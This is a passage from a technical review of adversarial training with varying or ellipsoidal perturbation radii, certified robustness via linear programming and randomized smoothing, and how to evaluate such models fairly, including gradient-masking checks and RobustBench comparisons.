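The version whose radii never go below 8/255 scored 54.08% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the version that also shrinks radii, so the robustness seems to come from the larger radii. Yang and Xu found a similar trade-off when they raised their cap by a quarter. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 48.89% to 51.72%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.31% to 86.93%.

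Using a larger radius for every image appears to give a worse trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) tested this with ReBAT, another adversarial training method. Raising the radius to 10/255 after the first cut in the learning rate lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2 points. In one-step training, Teymourian and colleagues found that N-FGSM lost 9.7 points of clean accuracy when the radius rose from 8/255 to 12/255. However, these experiments used other methods and networks. A fairer control would use a fixed radius equal to the average under the probability formula, with the same warm-up, but nobody appears to have published one.

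Smaller radii are clearly harmless only for images that the model misclassifies. Zhao and colleagues divided each batch into 32 groups by confidence and changed the radius of one group at a time. Reducing the radius to 4/255 for the four least confident images, most of them misclassified, raised accuracy by 1.06 points on clean images, 0.47 under PGD and 0.41 under the CW attack. This is a surprisingly large effect for 3% of the images, and the paper does not report variation between runs.

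Also reducing the radius for images that the model classifies correctly lowers robustness. Liang and colleagues raised the upper limit on the largest logit for the 5/255 group from 2 to 4, which moved more correctly classified images into that group. Clean accuracy rose from 85.32% to 87.71%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 55.58% to 52.13%. Yang and Xu's experiments with ρ are consistent with this, because tolerating more overshoot raised FGSM accuracy.

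The case for pressure therefore applies to images that the model classifies correctly by a small margin, but not to those it misclassifies. Too much pressure can also do harm in one-step training, where raising the radius of the least confident quarter of each batch to 16/255 made catastrophic overfitting more likely. Raising the radius of the most confident quarter to the same value did not have this effect. Multi-step training might behave differently. The reversed version of TART is not evidence either way, because its score measures direction rather than confidence.

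### Changing the radius and changing the weight

With a weight wᵢ for each example, the training objective becomes

(1/n) Σ wᵢ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ εᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

The radius determines which perturbed images the model trains on, and the weight determines how much each of them influences an update. For example, the two-feature classifier from the explanation of PGD has a score of 0.40 at x, which falls by up to 5 per unit of distance. With a radius of 0.04, the worst score is 0.20 and the loss is 0.60. Doubling the weight raises that contribution to 1.20, but the model still trains only on points it already classifies correctly. Raising the radius to 0.10 instead gives a loss of only 0.74, but the worst score is now −0.10, so training includes a misclassified point that no change in weight would have added.

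With a radius of zero, TART and moderate-margin training keep the unperturbed image in the loss, whereas a weight of zero would remove it.

GAIRAT gives more weight to images that PGD can fool in few steps, and MAIL to images with a small probability gap. WAT also adjusts weights with such a gap. Fakorede and colleagues compared all three with their own formula on CIFAR-10, using the larger network and a radius of 8/255:

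| Training | PGD, 20 steps | CW | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.1 | 55.0 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| WAT | 56.6 | 54.0 | 60.8 | 50.0 |
| MAIL | 60.5 | 51.5 | 59.3 | 47.1 |
| GAIRAT | 60.8 | 45.0 | 52.3 | 42.3 |
| Probability formula | 59.2 | 57.4 | 63.1 | 54.2 |

GAIRAT has the highest accuracy under PGD and the lowest under AutoAttack. SPSA causes more errors than PGD even though it doesn't use the model's gradients, so those gradients probably steer PGD in poor directions.

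In tests by Yi and colleagues, GAIRAT scored 36.03% under AutoAttack and standard training scored 35.89%, so they did not find the same weakness. They trained without crops and flips, which may explain the difference. GAIRAT's failure therefore depends on the training setup and doesn't show that every weighting method is flawed. Adding TART's radii to GAIRAT raised clean accuracy from 81.37% to 83.14% and barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack (36.26%).

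A method can also give doubtful images a smaller radius but a larger weight, as distribution-aware guidance does in its penalty on output differences. The weight ranges from 1 for the image with the largest radius in the batch to 2.33 for the image with the smallest, and any image that the model misclassifies under attack gets an extra 1.5. Removing the penalty raised clean accuracy from 82.67% to 84.32% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 60.44% to 58.71%.

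## Certifying ellipsoidal and per-example regions

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated region changes the model's prediction. A failed attack does not prove this, because a better attack might succeed. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. Two common certification methods, linear programming and randomized smoothing, extend from balls to ellipsoids with a small change to one formula. Giving each input its own region is straightforward with linear programming, but with smoothing it can invalidate the proof.

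### Linear-programming bounds

The linear program applies to networks of ReLU units, which turn an input a into max(0, a). While the perturbation stays in the region, each unit's input stays between limits l and u. If l is negative and u is positive, the program replaces the unit with three linear constraints on its output z: z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 3, a unit whose input is 0 outputs 0, but the constraints allow any output from 0 to 0.75.

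The loosened network can produce every output of the real one and some others. The program finds the smallest lead the true class's score can have over another class's score. If this lead is positive for every other class, no perturbation in the region changes the prediction. A negative lead is inconclusive because it may come from the loosened units.

Erdemir and colleagues adapt this method to ellipsoids. They use the dual program, in which every admissible solution gives a valid lower bound on the lead, and a calculation similar to backpropagation produces such a solution. Let ν be the vector that this calculation gives at the input. In a ball of radius ε, the worst perturbation lowers the bound by ε‖ν‖₂. In the ellipsoid ‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε, it lowers the bound by

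ε‖Ω⁻¹ν‖₂.

The reason is the same as for the worst perturbation under a linear loss. The paper omits the transpose of Ω⁻¹, which the formula needs when Ω is not symmetric. The limits l and u come from the same formula, applied layer by layer, so they also change with Ω.

For a linear classifier, the bound is exact. The two-feature classifier from the explanation of PGD, with the score 3.9 − 3x₁ − 4x₂, is wrong at the worst point of the disc of radius 0.10, so no certificate exists for the disc. The score is 0.40 at x and stays at or above 0.40 − √((3 · 0.10)² + (4 · 0.05)²) = 0.04 in an ellipse with half-axes 0.10 and 0.05, so the classifier passes there. It passes only because the ellipse is a smaller region inside the disc, which makes the test easier.

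The same caution applies to the spam-detection results. Erdemir and colleagues ran the program on 1,000 spam accounts with ε = 0.3, for one network trained on balls and one trained on ellipsoids based on the covariance of legitimate accounts. The table gives the percentage of accounts that received a certificate.

| Certified region | Ball-trained network | Ellipsoid-trained network |
|---|---|---|
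| Ball | 34.7 | 43.0 |
| Ellipsoid, Shapley weights | 72.6 | 74.7 |
| Ellipsoid, correlation weights | 76.8 | 78.4 |
| Ellipsoid, covariance of all data | 80.2 | 81.3 |

Each row counts regions of a different shape, so the rise from 34.7% to 80.2% doesn't show that ellipsoids make the network more robust. For standardized features, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix average 1, so their geometric mean is at most 1. At equal ε, the covariance ellipsoid therefore has at most the volume of the ball. With 31 partly correlated features, the ellipsoid could be much smaller.

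The correlation and Shapley rows are harder to explain. Erdemir and colleagues scale these matrices so that no entry of Ω exceeds 1, which makes the ellipsoids contain the ball at equal ε. A proof for the ellipsoid would then cover the ball too, so the ball should have the higher count. The certification probably used a different scaling than the paper defines.

Comparing the two networks within a row is fair because the region is the same. The ellipsoid-trained network is ahead by 8.2 percentage points on the ball, even though the other network trained on that region, and by 1.1 points on the covariance ellipsoid.

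### Randomized smoothing

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) point out in *ANCER* that verification methods of this kind did not scale to the large networks of most practical interest. Randomized smoothing does scale, because it treats the network as a black box. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, which adds random noise to an input x many times, applies f to each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class.

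Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, and f returns class A for a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. With two classes, g returns A for every perturbation with

‖δ‖₂ ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof looks for the f whose vote for A would fall fastest as x moves in the direction of δ. Among all classifiers that return A with probability p at x, this is one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The boundary has to lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x to give the right p, and the vote for A drops to one half when the input reaches it.

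A program estimates p from a large sample, often 100,000 noisy copies, and uses a lower confidence bound, so the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. At that confidence, the bound is 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, which limits the radius to 3.81σ. A larger σ raises this limit but lowers accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) reports clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 85.1% with σ = 0.12 and 67.4% with σ = 0.50.

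### From a ball to an ellipsoid

Noise can also have different strengths in different directions. Let Σ be its covariance matrix, so that the noise equals Σ^(1/2)w, where w is standard Gaussian noise. In the coordinates z = Σ^(−1/2)x, the noise is simply w, and the certificate is a ball of radius Φ⁻¹(p). A perturbation δ becomes Σ^(−1/2)δ in these coordinates, so the condition is

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p).

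This is the whitening step that corrected the ellipsoid attack, with Ω = Σ^(−1/2) and ε = Φ⁻¹(p). *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* proves its certificate with the same kind of change of variables, which also works for other norms and kinds of noise. Eiras and colleagues derive the same formula for Gaussian noise by bounding how fast Φ⁻¹(p) can change with the input. Erdemir and colleagues use quantiles of the χ distribution instead. For 31 features and p = 0.9, their formula gives ε = 0.93, while Φ⁻¹(p) gives 1.28, so their certified region is valid but smaller than necessary.

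If two features have noise standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.125, and p = 0.9, the certified ellipse has half-axes of 0.64 and 0.16, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With the same p, a standard deviation of 0.25 for both features would certify a disc of radius 0.32, which has the same area. If the uneven noise disturbs the classifier less than the equal noise does, and its p rises to 0.95, the ellipse's half-axes grow to 0.82 and 0.21, and its area is 65% larger than the disc's. The ellipse still leaves out a change of 0.25 in the second feature, which the disc covers.

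Eiras and colleagues therefore call one certificate superior to another only if its region contains the other's. An ellipsoid can contain a ball with the same center only if its shortest half-axis is at least as long as the ball's radius. They also report a proxy radius, the geometric mean of the half-axes, which measures volume. In many dimensions, one short half-axis barely changes the proxy radius. If one of the 3,072 half-axes for a CIFAR-10 image shrank to a hundredth of its length, the proxy radius would fall by only 0.15%, although an attacker could use that direction.

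Erdemir and colleagues also counted smoothing certificates on the spam data. With equal noise on all features, they certified 51.0% of samples for the ball-trained network and 61.8% for the ellipsoid-trained one. With noise that followed the covariance of legitimate accounts, the figures were 66.5% and 90.1%. Changing the noise changes the classifier as well as the region, because g depends on both f and the noise, so these counts again support comparisons between networks under the same noise but not between kinds of noise.

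### Fitting the noise to each input

One noise matrix for all inputs can fit some of them badly, so ANCER chooses a separate diagonal matrix for each test input. It starts with the noise level, equal across pixel values, that gives the largest certified ball for that input. Over 100 optimisation steps, it then adjusts the noise's standard deviation for each pixel value to enlarge the proxy radius while keeping the original ball inside the ellipsoid. The code enforces this condition only approximately, by adding the length of the shortest half-axis to the quantity it maximises.

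UCAN, the method in the 2025 paper on asymmetric noise, has three ways of choosing the noise. The first uses a fixed pattern with less noise in the centre of the image, and the second learns a single pattern for the whole dataset. The third, which gives the best results, uses a small neural network to generate noise settings for each image, including an offset that the method adds to the image along with the noise.

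The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, at several ℓ2 radii. For ellipsoids, the radius is the shortest half-axis. The first three rows, from Eiras and colleagues, use an 18-layer network with ordinary noise training. The UCAN row uses a 110-layer network.

| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, same for all inputs | 86 | 51 | 27 | 14 | 6 |
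| Equal, fitted to each input | 82 | 62 | 39 | 24 | 14 |
| ANCER | 86 | 77 | 53 | 31 | 17 |
| UCAN, generated for each input | 85 | 81 | 77 | 73 | 68 |

On ImageNet, ANCER raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 41% with fixed noise to 62%. Its average proxy radius was 1.98, compared with an average radius of 1.10 for fixed noise. UCAN had lower certified accuracy than ANCER at radius 1.0 (58%) but higher at radius 3.0 (43% compared with 32%).

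UCAN reports certificates for 73% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.5, which is surprisingly high. In Ma and Liang's tests, no adversarially trained network kept more than 34% accuracy under PGD at that radius. The networks differ, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but the gap is a reason to examine what UCAN's certificates cover.

### When the noise depends on the input

The smoothing proof compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise. If the noise depends on the input, the classifier uses different noise at x + δ, and the proof no longer applies.

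A one-dimensional example shows how the certificate can fail. Let f return A between −1 and 1 and B everywhere else. At x = 0, with noise of σ = 0.5, f returns A for 95.4% of the noisy copies, and the formula certifies a radius of about 0.85. Suppose the rule for choosing noise picks σ = 2 at x = 0.3. Only 38% of the noisy copies then fall between −1 and 1, so g returns B. The prediction changes at a distance of 0.3, well inside the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 at both points, f would still return A for 91% of the noisy copies at x = 0.3.

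Linear programming doesn't have this problem because the network stays the same whichever region is being certified. Each input can therefore have its own ellipsoid, even one chosen after training. Erdemir and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Chen Liu, Ryota Tomioka and Volkan Cevher that maximises the volume of such regions for trained networks.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* addresses the problem by choosing the noise based on the clean input x and keeping it unchanged for every perturbed version of x. Its theorem is correct for a classifier that does this, but in use the classifier receives x + δ and has no access to x. The paper's prediction algorithm generates the noise from whatever input it receives, so the certificate covers a different classifier from the one an attacker would face. The fixed pattern and the pattern learned for a whole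 dataset avoid this mismatch, but they improved the certified radius only slightly, and the fixed pattern lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The offset may explain the high figures. A generator that recognises the class of a clean image can add an offset that makes this class easy to identify under heavy noise. The vote would then be nearly unanimous and the certified radius large. An attacker who fooled the generator could change the offset, and the certificate doesn't account for that. The paper observes that the generator produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise, but does not test this explanation.

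### Storing the certified regions

ANCER repairs the proof by having the classifier store each certified input with its region and prediction. An input that later falls inside a stored region gets the stored prediction, so the prediction is constant on the region by construction. If two regions overlap, the result can depend on which input came first. To avoid favouring their method, Eiras and colleagues count an overlap as an abstention. They report that overlaps were too rare to affect the results noticeably.

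The memory-based repair slows prediction because the classifier has to run the full certification procedure on every input. With fixed noise, a user can classify an input with a short vote and compute a certificate only when needed. Certification took 2.7 seconds per image with ANCER and 1.6 seconds with fixed noise on CIFAR-10, and 147 and 109.5 seconds on ImageNet. Checking the memory also takes longer as it fills up, although search trees could reduce the increase. Eiras and colleagues recommend the method for offline uses where prediction time is not critical.

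A greater limitation is that the memory protects x only if x arrives before its perturbed versions. An attacker usually submits x + δ without submitting x first. If no stored region contains x + δ, the classifier chooses new noise for it and may return the wrong class and even certify it. The rarity of overlaps in the experiments is weak evidence about this case, because the test images were unperturbed and mostly far apart. Replacing the model also empties the memory, which removes the protection for all earlier inputs.

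### How much the noise may vary

Súkeník and colleagues judge the certificates of ANCER and similar methods invalid. They instead let the noise vary with the input slowly enough for a proof to account for the change. In high dimensions, even a small change in the noise level matters. For a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 nearly always has an ℓ2 length close to 27.7, with a typical deviation of 0.35. With σ = 0.475, the length is close to 26.3. The two ranges hardly overlap, so a classifier f could return A for nearly all noisy copies made with σ = 0.5 and B for nearly all made with σ = 0.475. A smoothing certificate has to hold for every possible f, including this one, however close together the two inputs with these noise levels are.

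The table applies when the neighbour has less noise than x. If the ratio of the neighbour's σ to x's σ is below the value shown, no certificate at x can include that neighbour.

| Dataset | Values per image | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

A ratio above the limit is necessary but may not be sufficient, because the table covers only the change in noise. A neighbour some distance away needs a ratio still closer to 1. With constant noise of σ = 0.5 and p = 0.999, the certified radius is 1.55. To certify a radius of 1 with varying noise on CIFAR-10, σ cannot fall by 5% or more anywhere within that distance.

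The valid certificate by Súkeník and colleagues requires a limit r on the rate of change:

|log σ(x) − log σ(x′)| ≤ r‖x − x′‖₂ for all x and x′.

At distance R, the noise level then lies between σ(x)e^(−rR) and σ(x)e^(rR). They prove that checking these two extremes is enough, because any level in between is easier to certify. The certified radius is the largest R up to which both extremes pass. The calculation becomes numerically unstable in very high dimensions, so they could not apply it to ImageNet.

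Their rule for choosing σ uses the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images. An isolated image gets more noise, on the assumption that it lies far from the decision boundary. With r = 0.01, one of their settings, the noise can vary only a little. Two CIFAR-10 images can be at most 55.4 apart, the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one, so the noise can differ by a factor of at most 1.74 between any two images, and by far less between typical ones.

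The benefits were correspondingly small. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, varying noise gave higher certified accuracy than constant noise for base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly at radii where constant noise reaches its limit of 3.81σ. At 0.50, varying noise generally gave lower certified accuracy. Clean accuracy did not differ significantly. On an artificial dataset that suited the rule, clean accuracy rose from 94.3% to 96.0% in two dimensions but stayed at 62.3% in 400. Súkeník and colleagues suggest that a distance that better reflects image content might give a better rule, but the limits in the table would still apply.

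*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) likewise finds that this approach removes the dependence on the order of inputs but does not notably improve certified accuracy over fixed noise. It describes choosing the best noise distribution for datasets as large as ImageNet as an open problem.

### Adaptive radii in certified training

Ordinary smoothing can still certify a classifier trained with noise or radii that vary between examples. The proof doesn't depend on how f was trained, so it holds as long as the final classifier uses the same noise for all inputs.

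According to Súkeník and colleagues, ANCER and two similar methods also propose fitting the noise to each example during training, but there is little evidence on whether this helps. The ANCER results above come from networks trained with the same noise level for all examples, so their gains come from certification alone. Súkeník and colleagues also used constant training noise in their main comparison, and UCAN trains its noise generator together with the classifier, which makes the effects of training and certification hard to separate. The spam experiments isolate the effect of training, but they compare an ellipsoid with a ball, neither of which changes shape or size between examples.

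## Testing a model trained on unequal regions

Few models trained on ellipsoids, cells or individual radii come with a useful certificate, so evaluators must rely mainly on attacks. The training regions do not determine where those attacks should search. Instance-adaptive training, CAT and IMA store radii only for training images, not for new ones.

If a tester derives the missing radius from the model under test, robust accuracy no longer measures robustness. If each image gets the largest radius at which an attack fails, much as in instance-adaptive training, every correctly classified image passes, and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy for any model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Under this rule, the network would score 94.78% on both.

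Radii based on confidence have a similar flaw. With the probability formula of Fakorede and colleagues, an image gets a radius of 13.5/255 if its probability gap is 0.9, but only 8.5/255 if the gap is 0.1, so a less confident model would get an easier test. Dividing all the model's output scores by a constant greater than 1 would also make the test easier, without changing any of its predictions.

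Every model has to be tested on the same region, and a few fixed radii are the simplest choice. Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, call attack success at fixed radii an "imperfect metric" for adaptive training, because some successful attacks may change an input's true class. A tester can check this by asking people to label a sample of the images that fooled the model. If many of the images no longer show the original class, the radius is too large.

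A full test then has six steps:

1. Before training, write down the test regions: the norm, the radii, any shape matrix or list of neighbours, and how an attack returns to the region.
2. Train the model and several fixed-radius baselines on the same data, with the same network and the same amount of computation. Repeat each run with at least three random seeds.
3. Choose the settings and the final checkpoint on validation images, and keep the test images for the end.
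4. Measure clean accuracy, and measure robust accuracy under AutoAttack at several fixed radii, including some above the radius that matters most.
5. Attack each model again with a method adapted to the model and to each region.
6. Compare models at equal clean accuracy.

An adapted attack projects the perturbed example back into its region after every step, using whitening for an ellipsoid or Dykstra's algorithm for an ℓ2 Voronoi cell. The Projected Displacement tests instead project AutoAttack examples only once, after the attack has finished, which can undo successful attacks.

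*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows why it helps to test at several radii. It compares training methods on CIFAR-100 at four radii. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM and N-AAER, a method designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, scored within 0.3 points of each other at the three smaller radii. At the largest, N-FGSM scored 0.00% and N-AAER scored 3.46%.

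In the same work, ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at the smallest radius, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points over three seeds. If two methods both vary this much, their means over three runs each must differ by about 1.2 points to be significant at the 5% level. The probability formula's gain of 2.0 points would be significant, but the calibration network and moderate-margin training gained 0.7 and 0.8 points over their ResNet-18 baselines, and confirming gains of that size would take more runs.

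### Baselines with the same clean accuracy and cost

Shrinking some radii usually raises clean accuracy, so comparing the method with a single fixed-radius model doesn't separate a better method from a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Training models at several fixed radii makes it possible to compare the new model's robust accuracy with that of fixed-radius training at the same clean accuracy.

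Ma and Liang's ℓ2 results for IMA allow a rough version of this comparison. IMA had 88.22% clean accuracy, between the models trained at radius 0.5 (89.10%) and radius 1.0 (83.25%). The middle column below is a straight-line estimate between those two models at 88.22% clean accuracy.

| Test radius | Fixed radius, estimated | IMA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| 1.0 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| 1.5 | 13.5 | 20.5 |

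At equal clean accuracy, IMA matches the fixed radius against small perturbations and does better against large ones. The estimate for the fixed radius may be too low, because a model trained at a radius of 0.6 could lie above the line. The test also used only PGD, and IMA had the advantage of starting from a trained network.

Instance-adaptive training on CIFAR-10 uses two or three times as many attack steps as fixed-radius training, so the fixed-radius baseline should also get longer training or stronger attacks to match the computation. Both models should train with the same number of extra images. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with one million synthetic images has a robust accuracy of 60.73%, and another trained with 20 million has 67.31%. The two also differ in their training methods, but the gap is three times the largest gain reported for any of the score-based methods.

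A weak baseline can make an ordinary method look good. The best ResNet-18 in the score-based papers had 49.96% robust accuracy, but RobustBench includes one with 52.48%, trained with better augmentation and without extra or synthetic images.

An undefended network belongs in the comparison because it shows how much robust training lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on RobustBench with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. An undefended WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0% on CIFAR-10. Instance-adaptive training raised the clean accuracy of a similar network from 86.85% to about 91%, recovering a little under half of the loss.

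### Regions of different shape

Erdemir and colleagues matched the average length of the training perturbations, but two regions matched this way can still differ in severity, even when the attack finds the worst point in each.

Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 1.2 on every test example. Perturbations of length 1 cannot fool it, but if half the perturbations have length 0.5 and half have length 1.5, the longer ones can fool it on half the examples, even though the average length is still 1. The average doesn't show how much the lengths vary, and they vary widely when the ellipsoids are long.

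The direction of a perturbation also affects how much it raises the loss. Take an ellipse with half-axes 2 and 0.5, and a loss that rises equally fast along both features, with gradient (1, 1). The worst perturbation in the ellipse is (1.94, 0.12), which has length 1.94 and raises the loss by 2.06. The worst perturbation in a disc of radius 1.94 raises the loss by 2.75, a third more. For a model that uses only the first feature, the ellipse is as severe as a disc whose radius is the length of the ellipse's worst perturbation. No single scaling of the ellipse is therefore fair to all models.

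The simplest solution is to attack every model in every region and compare only results from the same region, which removes the need to match regions. If the ellipsoid-trained model is more robust than the ball-trained one within the ellipsoid but less robust within the ball, the choice of model depends on which region better describes the real threat.

When two regions must be comparable in size, human labels are a better basis for matching them than length. The tester could enlarge each region until changes within it can alter the true label of the same small share of examples, say 2%. For tables of measurements, the tester could use what a change costs the attacker instead of human labels.

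An automatic severity score is harder to trust, because two scores that look sensible can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Muthukumar and colleagues scored a change to the background of a photograph and a change to the object in front. Projected Displacement gave the background change 1.4 and the object change 0.68, so it ranked the harmless change as the greater threat. The variant that counts only the object's pixels reversed the order, giving the background change 0.0 and the object change 1.78.

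### Two curves with the same area

Testing a model at several radii produces an accuracy curve. Models whose curves have the same average can suit different uses, as the following invented examples show. Radii are in units of 1/255, and accuracies are in percent.

| Radius | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 76 | 56 | 20 | 4 |
| Model B | 82 | 66 | 48 | 34 | 20 |

When the points are joined by straight lines, both curves have an average height of 49.75%. Model A is correct on 800 more images out of 10,000 at a radius of 8/255, but model B is correct on 1,400 more at 12/255. The curves cross at about 9.5/255, so the better choice depends on how large a perturbation the attacker can make. The average depends on the largest radius it covers, as does NAUC, the score used for Voronoi training. Over radii up to 8/255, model A averages 74.5% and model B averages 65.5%.

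Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, propose a score that also counts confidence. At each radius, an attack looks for the perturbation that gives the true class the lowest probability p. With m classes, the score at that radius is

max(0, 1 + log p / log m),

which is 1 when p = 1 and 0 when p is no better than an even guess. The adversarial hypervolume is the average of this score over radii up to a maximum, computed at ten equal steps. Guo and colleagues designed it to reveal differences that robust accuracy at a single radius misses, such as small improvements from weak defences.

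However, confidence is a poor measure of correctness. If a ten-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally, its score is 0.70. Doubling all its logits raises the probability to 0.9 and the score to 0.95 without changing any prediction. A misclassified image can also get a positive score. If the true class has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong class has 0.5, the score is 0.60. Guo and colleagues also describe a version based on the gap between the true class and the highest wrong class, which gives such an image a score of zero. Their main results use the first version.

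The table compares their CIFAR-10 results for three published models with the AutoAttack results on RobustBench, all for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. The clean accuracies match, which indicates that the models are the same.

| Network | Hypervolume | Robust accuracy, Guo and colleagues | Robust accuracy, RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.702 | 72.35 | 67.31 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.750 | 60.27 | 60.27 |
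| ResNet-18 | 0.708 | 64.23 | 55.54 |

The WideResNet-28-10 is the most robust of the three but has the lowest hypervolume. Guo and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less confident. The two measures also conflicted in tests of their own training method, where removing the synthetic images lowered robust accuracy from 63.62% to 61.53% but raised the hypervolume from 0.621 to 0.638. They nevertheless say that the full method was best on both measures.

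The accuracies also show that a weaker attack can raise measured robustness and change how models rank. Guo and colleagues used only the two PGD-based attacks from AutoAttack, arguing that Square Attack makes little difference. Their figures for two of the three models are 5.0 and 8.7 points higher than those on RobustBench, and the ResNet-18 overtakes the WideResNet-34-10. Their figure for the third model matches RobustBench exactly, so it may have come from the leaderboard.

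The full curve is more useful than either summary. If a report needs one number, accuracy at a radius chosen before training is easier to interpret.

### Signs of false robustness

A model can resist the attacks in a test because their gradients are misleading, a problem known as gradient masking. Three patterns in the results point to it:

- Accuracy is much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, as it was for MMA. A large drop under other new attacks, like the one in the retest of CAT, is a similar warning.
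- Accuracy rises when the attack gets stronger. A larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so true robust accuracy can never rise with the radius.
- Adversarial examples computed on another model work better than those computed on the model itself. A direct attack has more information and should do at least as well.

When measured accuracy rises with the radius, the tester can correct the curve by counting the model as fooled on an image at every radius above the smallest one at which the attack succeeded. This removes the contradiction but does not find any other adversarial examples the attack missed.

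Testing at a very large radius is another way to check the attack. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A model can label that grey image correctly for only one of CIFAR-10's ten equal-sized classes, so robust accuracy must be 10% or less. A higher figure proves the attack has failed.

AutoAttack can miss weaknesses, so beside its result RobustBench lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest value that any accepted attack has produced. In the following cases, the defence was added to an existing robust model. MeanSparse replaces internal feature values that are close to their mean with the mean, and the Neural ODE model adds a block intended to make the network's features stable. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate CIFAR-100 list.

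| Defence and dataset | AutoAttack | Best known | Existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 71.07 |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 44.78 | 42.25 | 42.66 |
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 71.28 | 64.20 | 66.56 |

Under AutoAttack alone, every addition seemed to improve its model by one to five points. The later attacks removed the whole gain. For MeanSparse, the attackers replaced the new operation with a smoother one when computing gradients. For the Neural ODE model, they transferred adversarial examples from the model it was built on. A tester can also attack a model with adaptive radii by transferring examples from its fixed-radius baseline.

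More random restarts can also strengthen an attack. Against a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, 30 restarts of Square Attack combined with one restart of a PGD-based attack lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, screens for gradient masking before the main attacks. One threshold is a discrepancy of 0.15 between attacks that use the model's gradients and attacks that do not. If this means 15 percentage points, a model as misleading as the Neural ODE one, which had a gap of seven points, could pass. Such thresholds help decide where to look first, but passing them is weak evidence of robustness. The framework also attacks in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, which is sensible for a model trained on unusually shaped regions.

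### RobustBench in 2026

In April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, none newer than 2024, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. For ImageNet, where the radius is 4/255, the average robust accuracy of 30 models was 46.69%, and the highest in mid-2024 was just under 60%. Muthukumar and colleagues observed in 2025 that progress on the leaderboard had levelled off.

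None of the ten leading CIFAR-10 entries is described as using a separate region for each example. Their titles and notes point to synthetic images, larger or better-designed networks, a different loss, and combinations of networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) likewise links the strongest results to 50 million additional images on CIFAR-10 and to larger models on ImageNet.

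MMA ranks 84th at 41.44%. Instance-adaptive training, CAT and IMA are not listed. Friendly adversarial training, which stops each attack early, ranks 64th at 53.51%. GAIRAT, which changes weights rather than radii, has 59.64%, far above the 42.3% that Fakorede and colleagues measured. But the GAIRAT entry used extra data, and an earlier model with extra data and the same type of network has 59.53%.

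These ranks are a poor test of individual radii, because MMA's entry is a small network trained without extra images. They do show that the best results so far did not require unequal regions. Testing whether unequal regions would improve a large model trained on hundreds of millions of images would require training the same model with and without them.

### The cost of changing an unfavourable decision

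A robustness test can miss an important drawback of robustness when a classifier makes decisions about people. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know what to change to get approved. Researchers call such a change recourse, and they usually measure its difficulty as the distance between the old and new applications. A model whose decision stays the same under all changes smaller than ε also denies recourse to rejected applicants who improve by less than ε.

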